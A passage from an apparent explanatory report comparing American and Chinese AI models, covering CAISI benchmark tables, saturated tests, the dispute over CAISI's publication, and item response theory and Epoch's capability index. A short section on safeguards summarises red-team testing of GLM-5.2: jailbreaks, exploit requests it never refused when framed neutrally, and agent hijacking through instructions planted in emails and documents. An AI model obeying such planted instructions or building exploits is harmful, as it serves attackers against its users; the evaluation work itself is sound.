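Each score in the table also applies to only one date and one test setup. In the joint test two weeks later, the odds ratio on ExploitBench was 9.9 with GLM-5.2 representing China and 6.7 with K3, so K3 cut the lead by about a third within that test. Comparing the July 8 ratio of 4.9 with the July 23 ratio of 6.7 would make the American lead appear to have grown, even though a stronger Chinese model came out in those two weeks.

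### What happens when a test runs out

The three mathematics tests contribute nothing to the scorecard, though they make up a third of its rows. On OTIS-AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, a model that misses one has odds of 29 to 1, and a second miss cuts them to 14 to 1. GPT-5.5 missed none, so calculating its odds would require dividing by zero, and no ratio exists.

The margins of error don't help here either. CAISI gives GPT-5.5 an error of 0.0 on that test because the formula returns zero for a perfect score, though the model could still make mistakes. GLM-5.2's score of 98.6 has an error of 0.8. One pass through the 30 problems would give an error of 2.1, so 0.8 is consistent with about 210 attempts, or seven passes. The margin therefore reflects random variation between attempts but not the choice of problems, which matters when there are only 30.

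A saturated test of high school contest mathematics shows that both sides can solve problems at that level, but not whether they are equally good at harder ones. Marking the cell "parity" would treat an easy exam as evidence that China had caught up in mathematics, so the cell should stay empty until results from a harder test are available.

OTIS-AIME was useful for comparing models in CAISI's first table but no longer in its second. In November 2025, the seven models in the table ranged from 58.3 to 91.9, and GPT-5 led the best Chinese model by 7.6 points. Eight months later, all five models in the new table scored 97 or higher. A knowledge exam can stop separating models at a lower score. In November, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 87.5 and 89.3 on MMLU-Pro, but 25.4 and 56.2 on SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI had dropped MMLU-Pro from its main table by the time it tested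 GLM-5.2, although its overall scale still uses the old results.

### November beside July

A second snapshot should show whether the lead is growing. The table below gives the best American and Chinese scores from CAISI's November table, with the odds ratios for both dates. A ratio below 1 means China led.

| Category | Benchmark | US, Nov 2025 | China, Nov 2025 | Odds ratio, Nov 2025 | Odds ratio, July 2026 | In both tables? |
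|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CVE-Bench | 66.7 | 50.5 | 2.0 | – | No |
| Cyber | Cybench | 73.5 | 40.0 | 4.2 | – | No |
| Cyber | ExploitBench | – | – | – | 4.9 | No |
| Cyber | CTF-Archive | – | – | – | 3.7 | No |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 66.7 | 56.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 | Yes |
| Software | PortBench | – | – | – | 5.2 | No |
| Science | MMLU-Pro | 90.2 | 89.3 | 1.1 | – | No |
| Science | MMMLU | 87.7 | 83.2 | 1.4 | – | No |
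| Science | GPQA | 86.9 | 83.8 | 1.3 | saturated | Yes, no trend |
| Science | FrontierScience | – | – | – | 1.7 | No |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 84.3 | 2.1 | saturated | Yes, no trend |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 93.1 | 0.8 | saturated | Yes, no trend |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | – | – | – | saturated | No |

Four of the 13 benchmarks appear in both tables, and three of those were saturated by July, so only SWE-Bench Verified shows a trend. No cyber test appears in both tables, so they cannot show whether the American lead in cyber grew or shrank. The ratios ranged from 2.0 to 4.2 in November and from 3.7 to 4.9 in July. Harder tests with different kinds of task could produce the higher range in July without any change in the models' relative ability.

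November's grades are also less certain, because CAISI published no standard errors with that table. The 10.5-point gap on SWE-Bench Verified would be about 3.4 standard errors if the models attempted the same 489 tasks as in July, so a US advantage is a safe grade. The 33.5-point gap on Cybench would pass with as few as 16 attempts, while the 16.2-point gap on CVE-Bench would need at least 72.

Even the one trend, a growing American lead on SWE-Bench Verified, is doubtful. The lead grew from 10.5 points in November to 14.3 in July, and the odds ratio from 1.6 to 2.8. But the American results in November came from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which CAISI itself described as older models, while those in July came from Mythos Preview, a model so new that the public couldn't use it. Without Mythos Preview, the July ratio is 2.2. Some of the growth comes from the choice of American models, but the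 tables don't contain enough information to work out how much.

Comparisons work much better between snapshots taken closer together. CAISI's May 2026 table for DeepSeek V4 Pro shares eight of its nine benchmarks with July's, and two models, GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro, appear in both with identical scores after rounding. CAISI probably carried the old scores over instead of running the tests again. On CTF-Archive, the odds ratio fell from 5.1 in May to 3.7 in July because GLM-5.2 solved about seven percentage points more of the puzzles than V4 Pro, whose score CAISI had to estimate from a subset. On PortBench, V4 Pro's 43.8 was still the best Chinese score. Over those ten weeks, China gained ground at hacking puzzles but not at rewriting programs, a difference that a single overall score would have obscured.

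### The same table for two laboratories

CAISI's July scores also allow a comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI under the same grading rule. The table leaves out the four benchmarks that gave no reading. It includes one OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, and two Anthropic models, so the last two columns repeat the comparison using only Opus 4.8, Anthropic's public model.

| Benchmark | Anthropic's best (Mythos Preview) | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Grade (odds ratio) | Anthropic, public only (Opus 4.8) | Grade (odds ratio) |
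|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57.2 | 40.7 | Anthropic advantage (1.9) | 38.1 | Parity (1.1) |
| CTF-Archive | 65.6 | 70.5 | Parity (1.3) | 48.4 | OpenAI advantage (2.5) |
| PortBench | 80.1 | 78.0 | Parity (1.1) | 60.7 | OpenAI advantage (2.3) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 89.6 | 81.0 | Anthropic advantage (2.0) | 87.1 | Anthropic advantage (1.6) |
| FrontierScience | 83.0 | 79.0 | Parity (1.3) | 79.5 | Parity (1.0) |

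Cyber has no single leader here. Mythos Preview is well ahead on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5 scored higher on the CTF-Archive puzzles, 70.5 to 65.6. But that lead is only 1.3 standard errors, so taken alone it could be chance.

British results show the same pattern. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives pass rates on UK AISI's expert-level short tasks of 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. On the simulated company network, however, UK AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Neither gap would be statistically significant either, but two evaluators with different tasks have now found GPT-5.5 slightly ahead on short puzzles and Mythos Preview ahead on longer or deeper tasks. The difference is probably real, at least on the long tasks.

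Software engineering benchmarks disagree more sharply when the comparison uses only public models. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 17 points on PortBench and lost to it by six on SWE-Bench Verified, and both gaps are more than two standard errors. Averaging these results into a software grade of "parity" would be wrong for both kinds of work. When benchmarks in one category disagree like this, the cell should show both grades and name the benchmarks.

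### Safeguards need a different scale

CAISI's July report also graded GLM-5.2 on security and safeguards, but these results don't fit the four grades above because neither country is competing to have its models refuse more. They also depend heavily on how the tester asks. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 blunt requests for help with cyberattacks, and the best of 30 public jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused when given the task of building an exploit with no openly malicious framing, so testing only the blunt requests would have overstated its safeguards.

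In a separate test, CAISI planted malicious instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents that an AI agent was reading. None of the 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. In September 2025, by contrast, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow such instructions. But automated attacks tailored to each model succeeded against GLM-5.2 sooner than against the closed American models.

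### Categories that come and go

The four capability categories appear in each of CAISI's three latest tables. The others come and go.

| Category | Sept 2025 (DeepSeek) | Nov 2025 (Kimi K2 Thinking) | May 2026 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | July 2026 (GLM-5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Misuse safeguards | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Political censorship | Yes | Yes | No | No |
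| Cost | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Adoption | Yes | Yes | No | No |

CAISI scored abstract reasoning as a separate category only in its May report. The category had one test, the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, on which GPT-5.5 scored 79 and V4 Pro 46, an odds ratio of 4.4 and a large American advantage. The July table omits the category, and the report does not explain why. The July overall score uses 15 benchmarks, which matches the nine in the table plus the six older ones that CAISI lists, so the overall score no longer includes the puzzles either. If removing them changed the measured American lead, it probably made it smaller.

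The July evaluation also omits cost, just after the comparison had shifted in favor of the Chinese model. In September 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In May 2026, V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. UK AISI provided a partial cost comparison in July, using cyber tasks that both models always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

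The censorship results caused the political trouble. CAISI measured the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers aligned with. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models did. In November, K2 Thinking aligned with about 26 percent of the talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 percent in English. CAISI had enlarged the question set between the two evaluations and warned against comparing their scores. The category then disappeared from CAISI's evaluations, so it never produced a trend.

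### The dispute over publication

The Action Plan had told CAISI to "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish evaluations" of how far Chinese models follow the party line. Khanna quoted that instruction in an August 13 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He called the missing results a "critical gap" and asked Lutnick to say by September 1 whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship.

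No public reply seems to have followed. The administration has an easy defense, since the words "as appropriate" in the instruction let it decide not to publish. But that defense doesn't explain why publishing was appropriate in 2025 but not in 2026.

The letter connects the missing results to a wider clampdown on CAISI, which other sources document. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. It adds that in May the Commerce Department took down a web page about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal story, attributes the June order to officials including Sean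 Cairncross, the national cyber director, and says it would last while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI. CAISI continued testing models internally.

The dates don't quite support Khanna's link, however. CAISI's May 1 evaluation of V4 Pro already lacked censorship results, a month before the order to stop publishing. Either someone made a separate decision about censorship earlier, or CAISI left it out for a more ordinary reason, such as a staff shortage. The public record doesn't show which.

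The June order also wasn't absolute, since CAISI published the GLM-5.2 report and the joint K3 assessment in July. The GLM-5.2 report is dated July 8 but includes Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so the final version came at least 31 days after the model's release, rather than the 22 its date implies.

Complaints came from both parties. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter at the end of June in which Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, pressed Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on the reports that CAISI had to stop publishing. Budd argued that published research helps American companies that build models and benchmarks.

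By November the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but still had no permanent director. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the center had stopped publishing its research and that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the center. AP puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

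A blank cell in a scorecard can have at least three causes: nobody ran the test, the test no longer separates the models, or the results stayed private. CAISI's censorship row might be blank for the first or third reason. It's better to write "last published December 2025" in the cell than to leave it blank, since a reader may think a blank cell means there was nothing to find.

New categories are still appearing, but they are coming from a company. In October 2026 the data firm Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions built with the renamed center. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. The models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67 percent, so the test can still measure improvement. DualChem also measures whether models answer questions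 they recognize as potentially dangerous, and most of the time they did.

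## Putting different tests on one scale

Developers and evaluators rarely run every model on every test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) collects scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Even though it leaves out models with three scores or fewer, it has only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible results, about a fifth. CAISI has the same problem on a smaller scale, since its November and July tables share few benchmarks.

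Averaging whatever scores exist doesn't work, because a model that took easier tests gets a higher average. Suppose three models took one or both of two tests, each with 100 questions:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | not taken | 80 |
| B | 90 | 40 | 65 |
| C | not taken | 60 | 60 |

The right order, from best to worst, is almost certainly C, B, A, because C beat B on the hard test and B beat A on the easy one. Average scores give the reverse order, and A comes first only because it never took the hard test. We can't average only the tests that all three models took, because there aren't any.

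### One number for each model and each question

Exam designers faced this problem long before AI evaluators did, because students often take different exams. Their solution, item response theory (IRT), estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI applies IRT by treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions.

The simplest version assumes that the odds of success depend only on how strong the model is and how hard the question is:

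odds = strength / hardness

A model with twice the strength then has twice the odds on every question. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. If θ (theta) is the logarithm of the model's strength and δ (delta) is the logarithm of the question's hardness, then:

ln(odds) = θ − δ

Odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success, so solving for *p* gives the formula that CAISI uses:

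*p* = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

Here σ (sigma) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. An AI model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is higher by 1, it succeeds 73 percent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95 percent. Statisticians call this the one-parameter model because questions differ only in difficulty. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts results well.

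The three models above are enough to fit the formula by hand, provided that all the questions within a test are equally hard. On the easy test, A's odds are 80/20 = 4 and B's are 90/10 = 9, so B's are 2.25 times A's. On the hard test, B's odds are 40/60 ≈ 0.67 and C's are 60/40 = 1.5, which is 2.25 times B's. B took both tests, and its odds fell from 9 to 0.67, so the hard test is 13.5 times as hard. Setting the easy test's difficulty at 0 gives these values:

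| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| δ, easy test | 0 (chosen) |
| δ, hard test | ln 13.5 = 2.60 |
| θ, model A | ln 4 = 1.39 |
| θ, model B | ln 9 = 2.20 |
| θ, model C | 2.60 + ln 1.5 = 3.01 |

The abilities rank the models in a sensible order, and C's odds of answering any question correctly are about five times A's, even though they never took the same test. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 23 for A on the hard test and 95 for C on the easy one. CAISI used the same method to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on the hacking puzzles.

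Four unknowns can always be set to match four scores exactly, but real data rarely fit exactly. Suppose A now takes the hard test and scores 10 instead of the predicted 23. No set of abilities and difficulties matches all five scores, so the evaluator's software finds the set that makes the observed answers most likely. In this case, the best fit gives expected scores of 77 and 13 for A and 93 and 37 for B, each three points from the real score. B's odds are now about four times A's. C's lead over B also grows, from 2.25 times the odds to about 2.55, even though neither model took a new test, because the fit lowers B's expected score on the hard test from 40 to 37.

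### What a point is worth

CAISI reports θ in points, with 400 points for every tenfold difference in odds. This is the convention of the Elo ratings that rank chess players:

odds ratio = 10^(gap in points / 400)

In May 2026, CAISI put GPT-5.5 at 1260 points, Opus 4.6 at 999, V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.4 mini at 749. The gap of 460 points between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro works out at 10^1.15, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds on the same task. What that means in practice depends on how hard the task is:

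| V4 Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance with 14 times the odds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

None of the benchmarks in CAISI's May table shows a gap nearly that large. The biggest measurable odds ratio between the two models is about 5, on the hacking puzzles, and the ratio on SWE-Bench Verified is only 1.5. This is partly because a benchmark mixes easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose V4 Pro solves half of a benchmark's tasks 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time, so it scores 50 percent overall. By the table above, GPT-5.5 would score 99 percent on the first half and 61 percent on the second, or 80 percent overall. GPT-5.5's overall odds would be 4 and V4 Pro's would be 1, a fourfold gap, although the gap on every task is fourteenfold.

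This mixing could explain the result on ARC-AGI-2. It is unlikely to explain the result on SWE-Bench Verified, where the two models scored 81 and 74, because nearly all the tasks would have to be either very easy or close to impossible for both models. V4 Pro is probably closer to GPT-5.5 at repairing software than at other work, which a scale with one ability score per model cannot show.

CAISI's 95 percent margin of error is plus or minus 28 points for each model. If the errors are independent, the gap is 460 points, plus or minus 40, so the odds are between 11 and 18 times as high. V4 Pro leads GPT-5.4 mini by 51 points, with a margin of 54, so the two could be equal.

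Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 1,000 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions the same. GPT-5.5's score of 1260 therefore doesn't make it 1.6 times as capable as V4 Pro, which scores 800. CAISI also fits its cyber scale separately from its overall scale, so one model's score on the cyber scale can't be compared with another model's score on the overall scale.

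### How much each test counts

If every question counted equally, the largest benchmarks would decide the result. SWE-Bench Verified has 489 tasks and OTIS-AIME 2025 has 30. In May, CAISI weighted its five categories equally, and weighted the benchmarks within each category equally. The software and mathematics categories each had three benchmarks in the July fit, so if CAISI kept this rule, one OTIS-AIME problem counted about 16 times as much as one SWE-Bench Verified task.

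Giving each domain equal weight is still a judgment about what matters. In May, abstract reasoning had only one test but carried a fifth of the weight, as much as all the mathematics tests together. Dropping it in July therefore changed the definition of overall capability much more than dropping one of 16 equally weighted benchmarks would have.

A heavily weighted test can also provide little information. The information one answer gives about a model's ability is proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of success. This product is 0.25 when the model has an even chance and about 0.01 when it succeeds 99 percent of the time, so the saturated mathematics tests did little to separate the leading models in July.

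The same quantity determines the margin of error:

standard error of θ = 1 / √(sum of *p* × (1 − *p*) over the questions taken)

For Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI had only the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, and the model scored 32 percent. If each task were a simple pass or fail, the standard error of θ would be 0.33, or about 58 points, and the 95 percent margin would be about 114 points either way. Ten times as many tasks would cut that margin to 36 points. ExploitBench gives partial credit, so these figures only illustrate the size of the uncertainty.

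The margin allows for luck but not for an unrepresentative test. If K3 is worse at writing browser exploits than at other cyber work, its estimated cyber ability is too low, and no calculation from those 41 tasks could reveal the error.

Having too few models is also a problem. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard IRT tools come from human testing, whereas AI benchmarks have far more questions and fewer test-takers, whose abilities may bunch together. CAISI's fits use 35 models, so each question's estimated difficulty is based on at most 35 test-takers.

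### Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a related formula but starts from cruder data. CAISI fits individual questions, whereas Epoch takes each model's total score on each benchmark:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, a term that CAISI's formula lacks. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A benchmark with both very easy and very hard tasks has a shallow slope, because each gain in capability brings only a few more tasks within reach.

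Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, with ARC-AGI, an earlier set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

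ARC-AGI separates models sharply near its own difficulty but poorly further away, where they all score close to 0 or 100 percent. WeirdML separates them less sharply but over a wider range. Because the slopes differ between benchmarks, one ECI point doesn't always change the odds by the same factor. A ten-point lead multiplies the odds by e^0.8, or about 2.2, on WeirdML and by e^2.1, or about 8, on ARC-AGI.

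Epoch has to choose a zero and a unit for its scale, because the formula doesn't determine either. Adding 50 to every C and every D wouldn't change any prediction, and neither would doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch fixes both by setting the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, at 150. Ho and colleagues' original paper fixed the scale with an old benchmark instead, and GPT-5 scored about 2.65 on that scale. CAISI only has to choose a zero, because its formula gives every question the same slope.

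Epoch's current method is Bayesian. It starts with loose assumptions, such as that capabilities could lie anywhere in a wide range, and uses the scores to work out which combinations of capabilities, difficulties and slopes are plausible. It then draws thousands of these combinations, allowing some benchmarks to be noisier than others. A model's ECI is its average across the draws, and its 90 percent interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Epoch fixes the values of the two anchor models, so they have no margin of error, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

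Epoch includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's scores lie between 10 and 90 percent. A model with only one benchmark score, as K3 has in cyber, would not qualify. This rule delays coverage of new models but keeps out estimates as uncertain as K3's.

Familiar tests make the scale easier to understand. In an earlier release of Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 on the scale, 7 percent on a mock high school mathematics contest, and 1 percent on FrontierMath, a much harder set of mathematics problems. GPT-5 scored 150 on the scale, 87 percent on the contest, and 25 percent on FrontierMath. The 20-point gap on the scale therefore corresponds to a gap of 80 percentage points on the contest but only 24 on FrontierMath.

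Epoch AI's *Overview* discloses that Google DeepMind funded the original paper and that some DeepMind researchers helped write it. The index includes Google's models, but Epoch has full rights over the index and publishes the code.

### Is there only one ability?

Both formulas give each model a single ability, which is reasonable only if models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others, as they do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

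These correlations partly reflect the passage of time. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks that cover long periods. Children's shoe sizes and reading scores are correlated across ages for the same reason, but among ten-year-olds shoe size barely predicts reading. Comparisons of countries usually involve models released only months apart, where the evidence for a single ability is weakest.

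Models with the same overall score can perform very differently on a particular test. In Epoch's earlier release, Grok 3 and one setting of Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had an ECI of 138.07, but Grok 3 scored 56 percent on the mock contest and Claude scored 36 percent.

That gap fits a broader pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the weighted combinations of benchmarks that explain the most variation in scores. The best combination gave positive weights to every benchmark listed and explained about half of the variation. This is the general ability that the index tries to measure. The next combination gave positive weights to computer-use and agentic tasks, and negative weights to video, visual puzzles and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, so Epoch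 called it "Claudiness".

Claudiness was only borderline statistically significant, and Epoch had to fill in many missing scores from similar models before the analysis. But more specific comparisons support it. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) calculated separate indexes for the two subjects. In most generations, Claude models scored higher on the software index than on their general index. Their weakness in math seemed to be shrinking, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had math indexes within a point of their general indexes.

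A single ability could fit most of the data for two reasons. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything at once, or developers may train separately for each skill that customers want, so that unrelated skills improve together. Epoch calls these possibilities "deep" and "contingent", and thinks Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent one. The difference matters for forecasts because, in the contingent case, a country that stopped investing in one skill would fall behind in it, but its composite score might barely change.

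A single ability also does not fully explain CAISI's own July results. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 on the overall scale but matched the newer Opus 4.6 on the cyber scale. If one ability determined both scores, GLM-5.2 should have matched the same American model on both scales, apart from measurement error.

The assumption of a single ability fails more obviously when people are scored alongside models. An average person does almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, and no single ability can produce both patterns. A 2026 extension of Epoch's index therefore gives every test-taker, human or AI, four abilities: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. Each benchmark draws on these in different proportions, and strength in one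 can make up for weakness in another. By its estimates, the best AI systems had passed every human group in scientific knowledge by the summer of 2026, but human experts still led on the visual puzzles.

The four-ability version predicted scores that the researchers had held back much better than the one-ability version. But they had results for only about 6 percent of the possible pairings of test-takers and benchmarks, and without extra assumptions each run gave a different answer. They had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. Assuming that newer models are better is also a problem when comparing countries, because part of the measured lead could come from release dates.

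### The size of a gap depends on the curve

Even if models had only one ability, the distances on an IRT scale would still depend on the logistic curve that the evaluator assumes. Someone could stretch the top of the scale, squeeze the bottom, and bend the curve to match without changing any predicted score or the order of the models. Only the gaps between models would change, and no one could tell from the scores which set of gaps was right. Critics of these indexes conclude that they rank models fairly well but have no natural unit of capability.

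Ho and colleagues' results contain an example. They compared their capability scale with time horizons, which the research organization METR measures by how long people take to do the tasks that an AI model can complete half the time. On the original scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year in a straight line. The two measures are related by this formula:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

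By this formula, a gain of 0.55 multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6. Progress looks steady on the first measure and explosive on the second, even though both rank nearly the same models in nearly the same order.

CAISI's points have a definite unit, the odds of success on a task, but they reflect only the tasks CAISI chose. A student who gets 90 percent on an exam has nine times the odds of answering a question correctly as one who gets 50 percent, but isn't necessarily nine times as good at the subject. Evaluators also keep adding benchmarks that separate the newest models, so a run of new coding tests would shift a general scale in favor of whichever developer is best at coding. Epoch AI's *FAQ* similarly notes that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

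The main defense of these scales is that they predict results. Ho and colleagues fitted the link between capability and time horizon on about 60 percent of the models and tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA-Diamond alone explained 75 percent, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62 percent. FrontierMath explained 97 percent, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

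This is good evidence that combining benchmarks beats relying on one, but weaker evidence for a single ability, because time horizons and benchmark scores have both risen, and almost any two measures that rise over time will correlate. Ho and colleagues also checked how well their scale reproduced the individual benchmark scores. It explained 71 percent of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 percent for those with more than 40. But the scale was fitted to those same scores, which makes them easier to reproduce.

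Predicting unseen results is a harder test, and versions that model several abilities have done well on it. In one experiment, researchers used such a model to choose which questions to ask. After seeing only 16 answers, they predicted scores on 112 new tasks with an average error of under seven percentage points. This accuracy is a strong reason to use such models to fill in missing scores in a table, but it does not help an evaluator decide whether a gap of 460 points is large.

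### Anthropic's private version

Anthropic began to report its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI or AECI, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It copied Epoch's method and used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, but added hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. To find out whether its own models were improving faster than before, Anthropic compared their recent rate of improvement with an earlier one. The recent rate was 1.86 to 4.3 times as high, depending on where Anthropic split the period in two.

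AECI and ECI scores are not comparable, even though they look alike. A model's score depends on the set of tests, and Anthropic's set is mostly different from Epoch's. Anthropic calls benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable choice could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Anchoring both scales to the same models would align their zeros and units, but they would still measure different mixtures of skills.

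The link between Anthropic's internal results and the public ones is also weak, because few models and benchmarks appear in both. In the example with models A, B and C, B was the only link between the two tests. If B had scored 50 on the hard test instead of 40, C's odds would have been about 3.4 times A's instead of 5.1, even with A's and C's own scores unchanged. Anthropic has more than one link, but it describes them as sparse.

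The top of Anthropic's scale is uncertain too. Most of the benchmarks were easier than Mythos Preview's level, so they could show that the model was better than its predecessors but not exactly how much better. To estimate the margin, Anthropic refitted the scale 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks. The refits show how much the score depends on which of Anthropic's benchmarks are included, but not how it would change with benchmarks that Anthropic never considered.

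Anthropic was still reporting the AECI in July, with Claude Opus 5. Anyone can apply the method to public scores, but outsiders can't reproduce Anthropic's numbers or place a rival's new model on its scale, because they don't have the internal tests or Anthropic's estimates of their difficulty.

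## Expressing the gap as points, percentages or months

Anthropic's index is private, but there are public estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones, and the 2026 figures seem to contradict each other. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March. CAISI put it at about eight months in May. Mint reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 percent in October. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the two countries were 18 points apart on Artificial Analysis' index by late November. Epoch AI calculates an average lag of seven months since 2023, and its newest update, from May 2026, finds that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months.

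| Estimate | Date | Test | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index | March 2026 | Arena ratings | Claude Opus 4.6 (1,503) | Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview (1,464) | 2.7% |
| CAISI | May 2026 | 16 benchmarks on one scale | GPT-5.5 (1260) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (800) | about 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | LiveBench | an Anthropic model (83.4) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (81.1) | 3% |
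| Artificial Analysis | November 2026 | Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (47) | 18 points |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | ECI | best American model each day | best Chinese model each day | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | ECI | best closed model each day | best open-weight model each day | 4 months on average |

Each row compares a different pair of models, and only Epoch's two rows share a test. But much of the disagreement between rows comes from expressing the gap in different units.

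### Votes and ratings

Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Rogelberg (2026), who covered the report for Fortune, also describes the shrinking gap as one in Arena scores. Arena turns the votes into ratings on a chess-style scale like CAISI's, where 400 points mean a tenfold difference in odds. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464. Dividing the 39-point gap by the Chinese rating gives 2.66 percent, which rounds to Stanford's number. (Dividing by the American rating would give 2.6.)

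A 39-point lead has a plain meaning on this scale:

chance that a voter prefers the leader = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

So voters would choose Opus 4.6's answer about 56 percent of the time. The 2.7 percent figure has no such meaning, because Arena's scale, like CAISI's, has an arbitrary zero. Adding 1,000 to every Arena rating would change the gap to 39 / 2,464, or 1.6 percent, and subtracting 1,000 would change it to 8.4 percent.

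Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford's conclusion that the gap "has effectively closed". A vote split of 56 to 44 on Arena gives that some support for the questions people ask there. But both models can answer many of those questions well, in which case the vote may depend on style. On CAISI's tasks, the same Opus 4.6 had about three times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of success (999 points against 800), while its odds of winning an Arena vote against ByteDance's model were only 1.25 to 1. The two comparisons use different Chinese models, but CAISI's harder tasks probably account for much of the contrast.

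The Next Web also says that the gap "collapsed" from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7 percent. The older figures are differences between benchmark scores, so the comparison mixes two units and can't show how far the gap fell.

### Percentages of a test score

Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 percent gap is at least based on a scale with a meaningful zero, since a model can score zero on LiveBench, a set of questions with checkable answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. The difference of 2.3 points is 2.8 percent of the higher score.

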